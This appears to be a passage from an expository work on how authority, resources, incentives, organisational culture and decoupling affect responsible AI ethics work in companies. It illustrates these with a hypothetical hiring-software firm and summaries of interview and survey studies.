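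Designers of ethics tools also can't control who has authority. A form can have a box for an approver's signature, but the company decides who signs it and whether that person may refuse. Designers can't control consequences either. One product manager in the 2020 study had trouble justifying fairness work because it didn't improve any of the figures the company used to judge the team. Another suggested showing a vice president each product manager's fairness record every quarter, in red, yellow or green. A designer could build that display quickly, but it would matter only if the vice president looked at it and asked about the red records.

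A designer might try to build authority and consequences into the software. A company's release system could automatically reject any model that failed a fairness test, so nobody would need the courage to object. This would make a failed model harder to release, because somebody would have to override the system, whereas at Birch they only had to write a phrase on a form. The system could also record the name of whoever overrode it.

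However, an executive would have to approve the automatic block, and somebody would have to choose the test, set the threshold and decide who could override it. If Birch installed the system, it would probably give the override to the product manager. Software also can't block a release over something it doesn't measure, such as the team's failure to speak to a single older applicant. And a block gives teams a strong reason to choose an easy test, so to work well it needs someone outside the team with the time and expertise to question that choice.

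Better tools would therefore fix many individual failures, but they aren't a general solution. Changing the organisation wouldn't be enough either. If Ash's toolkit used a meaningless metric, its strict rule would delay harmless products and let harmful ones through.

A large company could test how much tool design and reviewers' authority each matter by giving some teams a better toolkit, others a reviewer who can stop a release, others both and the rest neither. It would then count how often teams changed or delayed a model because of a fairness problem, and have outsiders test the released models. If the better toolkit helped as much without the reviewer as with one, that would be strong evidence that better design helps even where no reviewer can stop a release.

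## Organisational structure: authority, resources and measures of success

Birch's product manager approved his own checklist and earned a bonus for launching on time. Suppose the company then hires a responsible AI reviewer. She finds that the next version of its hiring software still ranks women over fifty too low and that fixing this would take three weeks, but the launch is on Friday. Whether her finding delays the launch depends on who can stop a release, who controls staff and time, what performance reviews reward, and where in the company she works.

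### Who can stop a release

If an ethics reviewer can only give advice, a product is released on schedule unless she persuades the product manager to wait. With a veto she can stop the release herself, but it still goes ahead if she is ill or has too many other systems to check. If the rules require her signature, the release has to wait until she has reviewed the product, which gives the product team a reason to involve her early.

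It also matters who can overrule an ethics reviewer. If the product manager's boss can do it with a quick phone call, the reviewer's refusal to sign off has little effect. If only the chief executive can, and must record the reason, people will ask for fewer exceptions, and it will be clear who is accountable for any harm.

At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held during a machine learning conference, 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to stop a system altogether, including employees with whistleblower protection, internal committees, investors and board members. They thought it most important that no other consideration could overrule a decision to stop a system.

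Such a veto would protect a reviewer from commercial pressure, but no one could overrule her if she blocked a useful product by mistake. Allowing an appeal to a board committee, which would have to give written reasons, would keep most of the protection and reduce this risk.

Few real reviewers seem to have this much power. In *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026), senior managers at 351 organisations described their most senior AI governance role. Its authority could range from approving or vetoing systems to a purely symbolic part. Many organisations that used AI had no formal role, and existing roles often lacked authority and resources. These findings may understate the problem, because the researchers looked for participants partly by searching for job titles such as "responsible AI lead".

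Engineers and professional ethicists often think that product managers decide whether to release a system. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the US and UK. All of them used generative AI at work or built it into products. The interviewees saw themselves less as gatekeepers, who make the ethical decisions, than as guardrails, who uphold standards set by their leaders. One simply trusted that colleagues elsewhere had already approved a tool as responsible.

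If engineers think the product manager decides, and the product manager thinks someone more senior does, a risk can pass through every level without anyone deciding what to do about it. But product managers may also understate their power, because it is hard to blame them for a release if they couldn't have stopped it.

### Who controls staff and time

Birch's reviewer needs a data scientist for two days to measure how badly the software treats older women. If all the data scientists work for the product manager, he can refuse to lend her one, and she will have to use a rough estimate to decide whether to block the release. A reviewer who has her own staff but no authority can measure the problem precisely and still fail to delay the release.

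In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, AI ethics staff had to work within schedules and budgets set by model developers or product teams. Some had time only for superficial checks. Their teams were short of designers, user researchers and policy specialists, whose jobs were often insecure. When companies assigned engineers and data scientists, they prioritised building models. Even senior people who did AI ethics work themselves often put new staff on products instead. Leaders tended to object when ethics work would cost money or delay a launch.

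A shortage of staff can also sustain itself. Practitioners in these studies described burning out because they had to do more than their formal jobs, and some said colleagues avoided AI ethics work because other projects had better resources. A team that keeps losing experienced people will probably achieve less, which makes it harder to justify a larger budget.

Resources also influence which ethics work people do. Of the people Smith and colleagues surveyed, 47% had taken steps to protect private data, but only 25% had audited a generative AI tool and 14% had done adversarial testing such as red-teaming. A product manager can read a supplier's privacy terms alone in an afternoon, whereas red-teaming usually requires trained colleagues and a budget. Training also costs the employer money, yet 43% had taken some, perhaps because it takes employees little effort once the company has paid for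 it.

### What performance reviews reward

If Birch's reviewer delays the release and prevents discrimination, the company's figures will show that the launch was three weeks late, but not that the company avoided a lawsuit. When the product manager points to lost sales, the reviewer can only respond with harm that might have occurred.

Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Staff in product teams often had to express the value of ethics work in clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left. Some argued instead that fixing a problem before launch was much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. People who volunteered for ethics work had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations.

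Some interviewees thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than missing ones. If Birch paid its reviewer for each system she reviewed, she would have a reason to approve systems quickly, and if it paid her for each problem she found, she would have a reason to report trivial ones. Birch could instead have outsiders test a sample of the systems she had approved, but that would cost more and take longer.

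One product manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". But more survey respondents named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like as a challenge (77%) than named a lack of incentives (37%), and a bonus for responsible work won't help managers who don't know what that work is.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether people's working conditions were associated with the practices they followed. Respondents who reported committed leaders, responsible AI principles or a generative AI policy were more likely to report each of eight practices. Clear incentives were associated with six of them, including audits and fairness testing. The exceptions were protecting private data and making systems more transparent, for instance by documenting them. This fits the idea that individuals can do some things without a reward if they take few resources, but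 that resource-intensive work needs the organisation's support.

The largest association was between having a policy and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.44. Smith and colleagues describe the practice as about fourteen times more likely with a policy, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. For example, if 3% of people without a policy did such testing, this ratio would mean that about 31% of people with one did, or about ten times the share. The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing.

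These results also do not show that policies cause the testing. The same people described both their employers and their own conduct, and someone who does adversarial testing is more likely to know that her company has a policy on it. Companies that already care about the work may also be the ones that write policies. Google funded the study, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees, with an assurance that it would not see their answers.

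### Central teams and product teams

A reviewer in a central team doesn't depend on the product manager for her pay or promotion, and she sees enough systems to notice when two teams make the same mistake. But she may not see Birch's hiring software until Wednesday. A reviewer inside the product team could have raised the problem months earlier, when her colleagues were choosing the training data, but the product manager would write her performance review. A company can get some of both advantages if reviewers work in product teams while a central manager sets their pay.

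Engel and Duske (2025), in *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*, recommend that senior executives be accountable centrally, while people in specialised roles across the company do the governance work. They used earlier research and interviews with nine AI governance leaders at multinationals to draw up a table of who carries out each task and who is accountable for it.

This can be hard to arrange when parts of a company are largely independent. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) assesses a multinational with more than 50 business units, in industries such as retail and hospitality. One responsible AI charter applied to all the units, but each had to work out how to follow it, and the group was still developing ways to check whether they did. Some units measured fairness when they evaluated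 models, while others looked only at performance. How much the group's guidance influenced a unit depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether somebody there championed it.

High-risk projects often had no single escalation path. A unit might also deal with an incident without telling the others, so another unit could repeat the mistake. The researchers proposed that the group set minimum standards and supply tools and training, while each unit applied them to its own systems and reported incidents. This seems sensible, but they did not test whether it works better than the existing arrangement. They worked for Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH. They relied on interviews and documents and had no direct access to the systems' code or data.

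### How the features depend on one another

Changing one feature of an organisation may achieve little if the others stay the same. If Birch gave its reviewer a veto but no staff, she would often lack the evidence to justify using it. If Birch gave her staff as well but kept paying the product manager to launch on time, he would have a reason to show her as little as possible.

Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, tried to map these connections at Microsoft. They drafted the model from 47 interviews with responsible AI specialists and people who build AI products, then developed it with 56 of the company's experts. In all, 90 people took part. *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025) is the peer-reviewed version.

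The model has 24 dimensions in three groups. Organisational foundations include leadership, policy, expertise and tools. Team approach covers how people work together, and practice covers tasks such as measuring and reducing risks. Teams can make little progress on practice without the other two groups of dimensions.

In the 2023 version, each dimension has five levels. On leadership and culture, a company at the second level has announced principles, but its top executives give ethics work no money or staff, so a few passionate individuals do it. At the third, the company encourages the work without rewarding it, and managers put it off, citing pressure to ship products. At the fifth, the company rewards all its AI teams for the work and doesn't release a product until it has dealt with at least the major known risks.

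Vorvoreanu and colleagues warn against averaging the scores. A company with excellent tools (level 5) and leaders who ignore the results (level 1) would average 3, the same as a company that scored 3 on both. They also suggest that leaders and teams rate the company separately, because a difference between their ratings can reveal a problem. For example, Birch's executives might believe the reviewer has enough time, while she knows she usually gets two days.

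The model also covers how specialists behave. A product team that gets a long list of dire warnings from a reviewer may give up because it can't tell which risks matter most. Birch's reviewer would probably do better to take one finding to the product manager, with an estimate of how long the fix would take.

The model records the beliefs about good practice of experienced people, many of whom worked for the same company. Its designers did not test whether companies at higher levels cause less harm. They described the top level as highly aspirational and advised against using the model to punish anyone.

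### Ethics work in 2019 and 2020

In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people, including product managers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff, in 19 organisations. Fourteen worked on AI ethics by themselves rather than in a team. Eleven of the 26 did the work as volunteers outside their official jobs, while the other 15 had official roles. In several organisations, leaders created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

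The researchers used the interviews to identify four questions that every organisation needs a way to answer. They sorted the answers into common practices, emerging practices and practices that people hoped for.

| Question | Common practice | Emerging practice | Hoped-for practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how do we act? | After bad publicity or pressure from regulators | Review systems before problems arise | Anticipate risks across the whole organisation |
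| How do we measure success? | Revenue and product figures | Organisation-wide measures of AI ethics risks | Count effects on society as results |
| What internal structures do we rely on? | Unclear roles, so people neglect work without consequences | Add review boards and escalation to existing structures | Make ethics work part of every product process |
| How do we resolve tensions? | Individuals use their own values and contacts | Rigid incentives discourage people from dealing with them | Follow the organisation's mission at every level |

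The last row shows that formal arrangements are not always an improvement. When people resolve tensions informally, a persuasive engineer may win an argument against a risky feature. If the company then sets formal targets that reward only growth, that argument becomes harder to win.

Rakova and colleagues drew on Orlikowski to explain why the same effort can succeed in one organisation and fail in another. They also compared their interviewees to Debra Meyerson's "tempered radicals", employees who press for change from inside through small, persistent steps. These employees rely on their standing with colleagues and present the change in terms that appeal to the organisation's interests.

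One interviewee circulated screenshots of a system's problematic results to influential colleagues. Others raised hypothetical questions in meetings, such as what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out. These tactics sometimes worked, but several people said that colleagues listened to them because they were senior, so a junior employee who sent the same screenshots might get no reply. Tempered radicals also have to do the ethics work and try to change the organisation on top of their ordinary jobs. Some interviewees described stress, and some had left their employers by the time the researchers submitted the study. A company that depended on such a person may lose most of its capacity for ethics work when she leaves.

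The figures can't show what share of companies worked this way. Twenty-one of the interviewees were in the United States, and the researchers found participants partly through other participants' recommendations. All the interviewees already did AI ethics work, so the sample leaves out companies where nobody did.

### What has become routine since 2023

Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published up to August 2025. Besides the growth in fairness testing, documentation and specialised jobs, they found that more companies had set explicit goals for explaining their models' decisions and used internal audits to check them. Some had replaced voluntary guidelines with compulsory checklists, or required AI tools to meet risk thresholds before use. More companies also had cross-departmental committees. In Rakova and colleagues' terms, several emerging practices had become fairly common.

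Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so part of the change may come from whom researchers recruited. One study, by Vaast, avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies mention the low priority of AI ethics work. Both findings can be true. A company might hire ten ethics specialists and 500 engineers in the same year, which would give it a real ethics team but leave each specialist with far more systems to review. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report more dedicated roles alongside large differences in staffing. The figure of 120 combines studies from all six years, so it can't show whether the complaint is becoming rarer.

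Most of the studies relied on interviews, which are good for learning how people explain a decision but much worse for establishing what would have happened with a different manager or a reviewer who had more time. Participants were mostly Western, and 130 of the studies included people in the United States. Few studies looked specifically at generative AI. Deng and colleagues called for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the speed of development may create different problems.

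### Structure and the profit motive

A sceptic could object that "structure" is just another name for the profit motive. On this view, Birch rewards launches because they bring in money and gives its reviewer few staff because her work doesn't. If fairness became profitable, the company would soon reorganise.

Much of the evidence fits this view. Deng and colleagues attribute the shortage of resources to companies' pursuit of profit and speed. Start-ups, which often struggle to survive, give ethics work even less support than large technology companies do. Practitioners named four ways to win more support, all of which concern cost or revenue at least in part: making the work easier, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, and citing present and future regulation.

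But if profit explained everything, firms under similar commercial pressure should treat ethics work similarly. Smith and colleagues found that the practices people reported varied with their leaders and policies, even after accounting for industry and firm size. This is weak evidence against the objection, because two retailers of the same size can be under very different pressure if one dominates its market and the other is close to bankruptcy.

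In the multinational with more than 50 business units, some units tested for fairness and others didn't, even though they all had the same parent company and charter. They worked in different industries and under different laws, so the commercial value of fairness testing probably varied between them.

Smith and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Sloane and Zakrzewski of German start-ups, where ethical practices succeeded when people treated them as both an individual and a collective responsibility. This approach drew on Germany's tradition of group decision-making in companies. The finding suggests that even start-ups can organise ethics work well, though this tradition may be hard to copy elsewhere.

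The objection is also flawed because a company's interest in profit doesn't settle whose costs count in a particular decision, or over what period. Birch's product manager gets his bonus in December. If rejected applicants sue, it may be three years later, when he has moved to another job and the legal department has to pay from its budget. Launching on Friday could therefore be profitable for him but bad for the company. In that case, even owners who cared only about money would have a reason to give the reviewer more authority and change how they pay the product manager.

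The objection is much stronger when the company never pays for the harm it causes. A woman whom Birch's software rejects may never learn that it ranked her below a less qualified man, so she won't sue or complain to a journalist. A perfectly organised company that cared only about profit could then find the flaw, estimate what it would cost, and launch on Friday anyway.

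## Organisational culture: what counts as a problem and who may raise it

An ethics reviewer with a veto and her own staff can act only on problems that she finds or that somebody brings to her. Organisational culture affects whether employees see a problem and whether they raise it. An engineer at Birch might notice that the hiring software marks applicants down for gaps in their employment and think nothing of it, because such models often do that. Or she might think it unfair to people who have cared for a sick parent, but keep quiet because she expects that raising it would only annoy her manager. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study of AI in anti-trafficking work, treats responsible AI partly as a question of how concerns become visible and how people judge their significance.

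### Schein's three levels

The psychologist Edgar Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divided culture into three levels according to how easily an outsider can see them.

Artefacts are what a visitor can see or hear, such as the offices, the way people talk, the stories they tell about the company and how they behave in meetings. They are easy to observe but hard to interpret. The Egyptians and the Mayans both built pyramids, but the Egyptians used them as tombs and the Mayans as both tombs and temples. A visitor to the Thursday release meeting would notice the silence, but whether she took it as a sign of fear or trust might depend on where she had worked before.

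Espoused values are what members say they believe. Many start as one person's proposal. When sales fall at a young company, a manager may suggest more advertising because she believes it always works, and her colleagues can still disagree. If they try it and sales recover, they start to share her belief. After enough successes they forget that anyone doubted it, and it becomes a basic assumption, the deepest of Schein's levels of culture. Members take basic assumptions so much for granted that they dismiss anyone who doesn't share them as foreign or crazy.

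A company can't use sales figures to test a moral belief in this way. Schein thought that groups come to take moral beliefs for granted because members keep reinforcing them in one another. This puts AI ethics work at a disadvantage, because Birch learns within weeks whether a launch brought in customers but may never learn whether the software treated applicants fairly. Experience therefore confirms the belief that launching on time is good far more often than the belief that some launches should wait.

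Schein's levels fit Giddens's theory fairly well. Espoused values are mostly discursive knowledge, which people can put into words, and basic assumptions are mostly practical knowledge. Some assumptions concern meaning (Giddens's "signification"), such as the belief at the release meeting that "ready" means a complete slide. Others concern norms ("legitimation"), such as the belief that a question embarrasses the team.

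But Schein and Giddens would explain the silence differently. Schein held that members of a group vary little in their basic assumptions, so people at the meeting might keep quiet because none of them sees a reason to object. Giddens gave more weight to power and sanctions, so in his account they could all have private doubts but fear the chair's reaction. A company needs to know which is happening, because protection from retaliation would help only people who are afraid.

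### Published values and personal character

Schein classed published lists of values as artefacts and warned that espoused values may be only rationalisations or hopes. Hewlett-Packard, for example, was famous for promoting teamwork and consensus, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

In January 2026, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which protects employees' right to report problems, including AI safety problems. The policy is a formal rule, and the accompanying praise of "rigorous debate" is an espoused value. Neither shows what employees expect to happen if they speak up. Their expectations may depend more on how they interpret events such as the company's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports both sides'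 conflicting explanations of the dismissals.

Outsiders who grade companies often have only the companies' documents to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's framework 75% for "speak-up culture" because it promises anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. The score is reasonable for a document, but xAI's staff could be much more or less willing to speak up than the score suggests.

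Culture also differs from the character of an organisation's staff. Schein pointed out that someone who holds an assumption alone can correct it fairly easily, because she will notice that nobody else shares it. People who share an assumption keep confirming it for one another. A company could therefore hire only conscientious people and still release harmful systems, if they all assumed that the standard tests would catch anything serious.

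Confidence in one's own character can hinder ethical work. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), an interview study, found that people sometimes see being ethical as part of who they are, and warned that good intentions without expertise can do harm. Criticism is also awkward when it seems to question a colleague's goodness. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2025), in *RAI Advocacy*, describe research on the "moral-mum effect", employees' reluctance to raise moral objections at work. The same research suggests that people dissent more readily when their leaders regularly talk about ethics.

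### Technical findings and opinions

Suppose Birch's reviewer reports that the software ranks women over fifty too low, and that several older applicants gave up because they found its recorded video interview humiliating. The engineers log the ranking as a defect, number it and assign it to someone. They call the humiliation "feedback", which nobody has to act on.

A doctoral dissertation at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte examined this kind of judgement through fieldwork and interviews with 28 AI technologists. It argues that responsible AI work carries a diffuse "epistemic stigma", which comes from a conflict over what counts as knowledge and from the moral weight people attach to ways of working, rather than from the physical or social taint that "stigma" usually suggests. Principles of responsible AI often clash with the technical rationality that dominates technology companies,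 so technologists used various tactics to make ethical issues acceptable to discuss.

Duran and colleagues described similar tactics after interviewing 22 advocates of responsible AI (RAI), 16 of whom worked for the same large technology company. One advocate avoided the term "RAI" with a product team and talked about good user experience instead. Another told a team that its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails was already a responsible AI measure. These tactics didn't always work. One advocate prepared a business case for an executive, who took it as a claim that the technology was racist.

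*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), which draws on 75 interviews with technologists, found that some ethics practices had gained a degree of legitimacy by using quantification and automation. But some worthwhile work is hard to quantify. When one of Duran's advocates proposed research on inclusion or sustainability, their boss asked how much carbon it would remove.

Engineers rightly like measurements, because other people can repeat them and they can show that a worry is mistaken. The preference becomes harmful when people treat whatever they haven't measured as unimportant. Birch's engineers could easily count how many applicants of each age abandon the video interview, and ask some of them why. They don't, because they have already classed the complaint as an opinion.

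Official recognition may not solve the problem. The Charlotte dissertation found that organisational structures hide much of the effort in responsible AI work, but that once the work is recognised, people have to spend more time describing it in terms the company accepts.

People who keep getting this reaction may stop trying. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), participants described exhaustion after colleagues repeatedly dismissed their fairness concerns as impractical, and the study suggests that some may eventually withdraw or accept the institution's norms. One of Duran's advocates decided to work mainly with people who already cared. This was a sensible use of limited time, but the least interested teams then hear the fewest objections and could easily mistake this for agreement.

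These studies mostly present the advocates' side. Colleagues who dismissed the advocates might say that some proposals were vague, or that the advocates didn't understand the product. Interviews with advocates can't show how often those objections were right.

### Permission to criticise

Some concerns go unmentioned because of who has them. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) examines the "license to critique", a term from research on corporate sustainability standards. That research found that a standard makes it legitimate to criticise what it lists and can make criticism of anything else seem out of bounds.

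The researchers recruited 16 people in four existing teams: two at an American technology company, one at a European streaming company and one made up of activists. Each team spent 90 minutes playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game that pairs an AI application (such as autonomous food delivery) with a user or event (such as a blind user or a plague of locusts). The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game compared with their usual discussions of AI ethics.

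At the companies, people often limited criticism by calling it out of "scope". This means that the group doesn't expect to act on a concern, not that the concern is wrong. A participant recalled someone raising the climate impact of large language models in a big meeting, to no effect, because staff had been told to use the models. Engineers sometimes dismissed a possible harm as an "edge case". Internal ethics tools narrowed discussion further with specific questions, such as whether a system used protected demographic data.

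A meeting needs some limits to finish on time, but it matters whether a concern that is out of scope in one meeting can be raised in another. Birch's fairness review can reasonably exclude the question of whether software should rank job applicants at all, as long as the board or someone else with authority debates it.

A manager's presence can also discourage people from raising problems, though it doesn't always. During the game, one participant mentioned the surveillance software on company laptops but said she wouldn't raise it in front of managers. Members of another team, who played with their manager present, said they didn't censor themselves. They had long experience of working together on ethics.

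Status affected whose criticism seemed credible. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken instead. Another woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was trying to save her disagreements for what mattered most to her. A very senior man joked that he would talk about anything. Some of the activists also doubted their right to criticise AI without technical training, so deference to engineers isn't limited to companies.

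The game did get people talking. One man revealed that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. His teammates had never heard this, although they often discussed safety. But participants thought people were this open only because the game had no consequences. One had seen people in ethics training talk freely about hypothetical cases but become defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues concluded that games probably won't change products directly, though they may help critics find allies.

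The study had only 16 participants, so it can't show how much gender or rank matters in general, and the paper warns against applying its results directly elsewhere. The teams that took part may also be more open than most, since many others refused, citing the sensitivity of their work.

### Disagreement about values in 2022

Even people who feel free to speak may disagree about which values matter. For *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners in 10 organisations, including engineers, designers, product managers and policy staff, in the spring of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. All but one of the practitioners worked for a US-based organisation.

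In some organisations, AI ethics work started with individuals, whom one manager called "responsible innovation vigilantes". They could choose values that suited their own product, and people outside engineering could lead. But they had to persuade and teach their colleagues on top of their normal jobs, often without official recognition, and at least two practitioners gave up.

In other organisations, management chose the values. This brought support and a clear direction, but left teams little to discuss. One engineer said that by the time a project reached their desk, "the ethics of it was cleared". Central advisory teams were supposed to help, but product teams often didn't know whom to contact. The manager of one advisory programme called the arrangements "hodgepodge". Some teams came with a list of possible harms, some came because somebody had sent them, and some didn't know the programme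 existed.

Eighteen of the 23 were comfortable discussing privacy and security, which they contrasted with less familiar values such as explainability and robustness. Companies already had compliance departments and dedicated staff for privacy, so teams under pressure tended to deal with it first. This apparent shared moral priority may therefore partly reflect a company's past spending decisions.

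People in different jobs also had different evidence about the same value, so a team can't decide how to apply transparency or fairness just by agreeing that they are good. A user experience researcher in finance described a team that wanted to make its model transparent by adding many explanations. User feedback showed that the explanations made people trust the feature too much. A healthcare practitioner warned that a model might correctly predict more illness in an ethnic group with a higher risk, and that someone who applied a fairness rule without medical knowledge could mistake this for bias.

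Deng and colleagues found that companies have since created more specialised roles and compulsory reviews, so the confusion about whom to ask may be less common now. The earlier study still shows that bottom-up and top-down arrangements each had a drawback.

### How exceptions become normal

On 28 January 1986, the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, had warned that cold could stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints between booster segments. They had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but the company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

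The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had followed it consistently before the Challenger disaster, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had thought at first that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to schedule. Engineers could examine the O-rings only after a shuttle returned. Each time they found a problem they fixed it, for example with heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept coming back. NASA gradually came to see the O-rings as an acceptable risk. By the night before the launch, the engineers who objected had to show that launching was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

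In her 1996 book, Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". AHRQ (2005), an American health research agency, summarises two causes she identified besides the schedule: knowledge was scattered among secretive groups, and people minimised or explained away unwelcome test results.

The process resembles Schein's account of how a successful solution becomes an assumption. It is dangerous because a run of successes is weak evidence that the risk of a rare failure is low. If a flaw destroyed one flight in 25 on average, there would still be about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

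In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on re-entry because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Vaughan joined the investigation board, whose findings were similar to those on Challenger. This suggests that replacing individual managers doesn't remove the problem. But both cases come from one agency, and researchers studied them because they ended in disaster. Organisations also accept many known flaws that never hurt anyone, so two accidents can't show how often accepting a flaw leads to disaster.

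AI releases can follow the same pattern, as they did at Birch once "known limitation, to be revisited" had become an ordinary entry on the form. The comparison with Challenger is limited, though, because NASA had engineering standards to deviate from, whereas many AI teams have never agreed on how much unfairness is too much. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported the view of two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, that AI labs have often not deployed internal safeguards. Vaughan's concept of normalised deviance would apply if the labs had a rule requiring the safeguards and got used to breaking it, but not if they never had such a rule, or if they considered the risk and chose to accept it.

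NASA also had clearer evidence of failure than Birch does. It could inspect the O-rings after a flight, and nobody could overlook the explosion. Rejected applicants seldom know enough to complain, so Birch can mistake a lack of complaints for a lack of harm. Birch can, however, test its software on thousands of invented applicants before release and withdraw it afterwards, whereas NASA couldn't recall a shuttle in flight. But because companies often change a model substantially between versions, a good record with one version may be even weaker evidence about the next than one shuttle flight was about another.

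### Whether "culture" explains anything

A sceptic could extend Archer's criticism of Giddens to all cultural explanations, and call them circular when researchers infer the culture from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Schein recognised part of this problem in an early article, *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, where he noted that an observer can describe how a group behaves but often can't understand why.

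The objection is right about many everyday uses of "culture", but it doesn't rule out every cultural explanation. Saying that a glass broke because it was brittle is empty if the only evidence is the broken glass, but brittleness is useful when engineers measure it beforehand to predict what will break. A researcher can do the same with culture by measuring people's beliefs separately from the behaviour she wants to explain, preferably beforehand, and checking whether the beliefs predict it. She also needs to rule out simpler explanations, such as a lack of time or a real absence of problems.

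Researchers can measure psychological safety, which is employees' belief that they can ask questions and make mistakes without bad consequences. *Safety First* (2026) used survey data from 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm and found that psychological safety predicted whether they adopted AI tools, but not how often or how long they used them afterwards. The study was about using AI, not objecting to it, but it shows that explaining behaviour by employees' beliefs needn't be circular. If the link were true by definition, it would have held for frequency and duration too. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) is closer to the subject because its scale separately measures open voice and dissent about AI.

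*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so 82% is not the share who kept quiet about safety. The survey came from a marketing agency rather than independent researchers, and it is weak evidence of how common silence is.

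The most common reason people gave for keeping quiet was fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42%), and 40% feared losing company shares they held or expected to receive. Shares are part of pay, which belongs to an organisation's structure. A company whose staff keep quiet to protect their shares would do better to change the terms of those shares than to run a workshop on openness.

Another survey, by the AI company Writer, covered employees who use AI at work. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reported that 28% had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased results, and that three in ten didn't feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally. The respondents didn't necessarily build AI, so the figures can't be compared directly with Movchan's.

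Surveys like these can detect fear much better than they can detect shared assumptions. An engineer who assumes it is fair to mark applicants down for employment gaps will truthfully answer that she has never kept quiet about a concern, so a company full of such engineers would look open. To find such assumptions, a researcher could describe the same flaw to teams in several companies, ask whether it should delay a release, and later compare the answers with what the teams did when they found a similar flaw.

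Such research requires access, which AI companies don't always welcome. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that one company sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels. AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It asks what concerns people could raise, what stops them and how their employers evaluate what they report. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare the companies, so the results may show how common silence is among respondents but not whether it varies between developers.

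## Companies: when ethics commitments are separated from decisions

Suppose Birch's customers start asking whether it has a responsible AI policy. Birch publishes one, appoints a reviewer and mentions both in its sales brochure. This satisfies the customers, but Birch keeps launching every Friday as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, which means a gap between an organisation's stated policies and what it does, or between what it does and the results it claims to seek.

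### Why an organisation keeps a rule it doesn't follow

The idea comes from a 1977 article by the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. They argued that an organisation needs legitimacy as well as efficiency, meaning customers, investors and governments have to accept it as a proper organisation of its kind. Outsiders can seldom watch the daily work, so they look for the departments, policies and procedures they expect such an organisation to have.

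Following these structures strictly may make the work slower or more expensive, but an organisation that refused to adopt them would lose legitimacy. It can avoid both problems by adopting the structures and shielding its core work from them. Managers don't inspect the work closely, and goals stay too vague for anyone to prove a failure. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, give the example of school principals who introduce a formal scheme to improve teaching but seldom visit classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

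Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation has a rule but doesn't follow it, as when Birch's reviewer never sees the software before launch. In means-ends decoupling, it follows the rule but the rule does little to achieve its purpose, as when she checks every release for fairness with a test that ignores age. Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling was becoming more common, because outsiders now tend to treat a company that ignores its own policy as morally at fault. They expected it especially where results are hard to measure. AI ethics work is likely to fit that description, since its best result is often harm that never happens.

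Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Birch's chief executive may sincerely believe in the policy, since she sees a completed form for every release. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never felt a need to consult its fairness team. He said the company was "well-managed" and ethical problems "rarely surface". But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer, but he may also have believed what he said.

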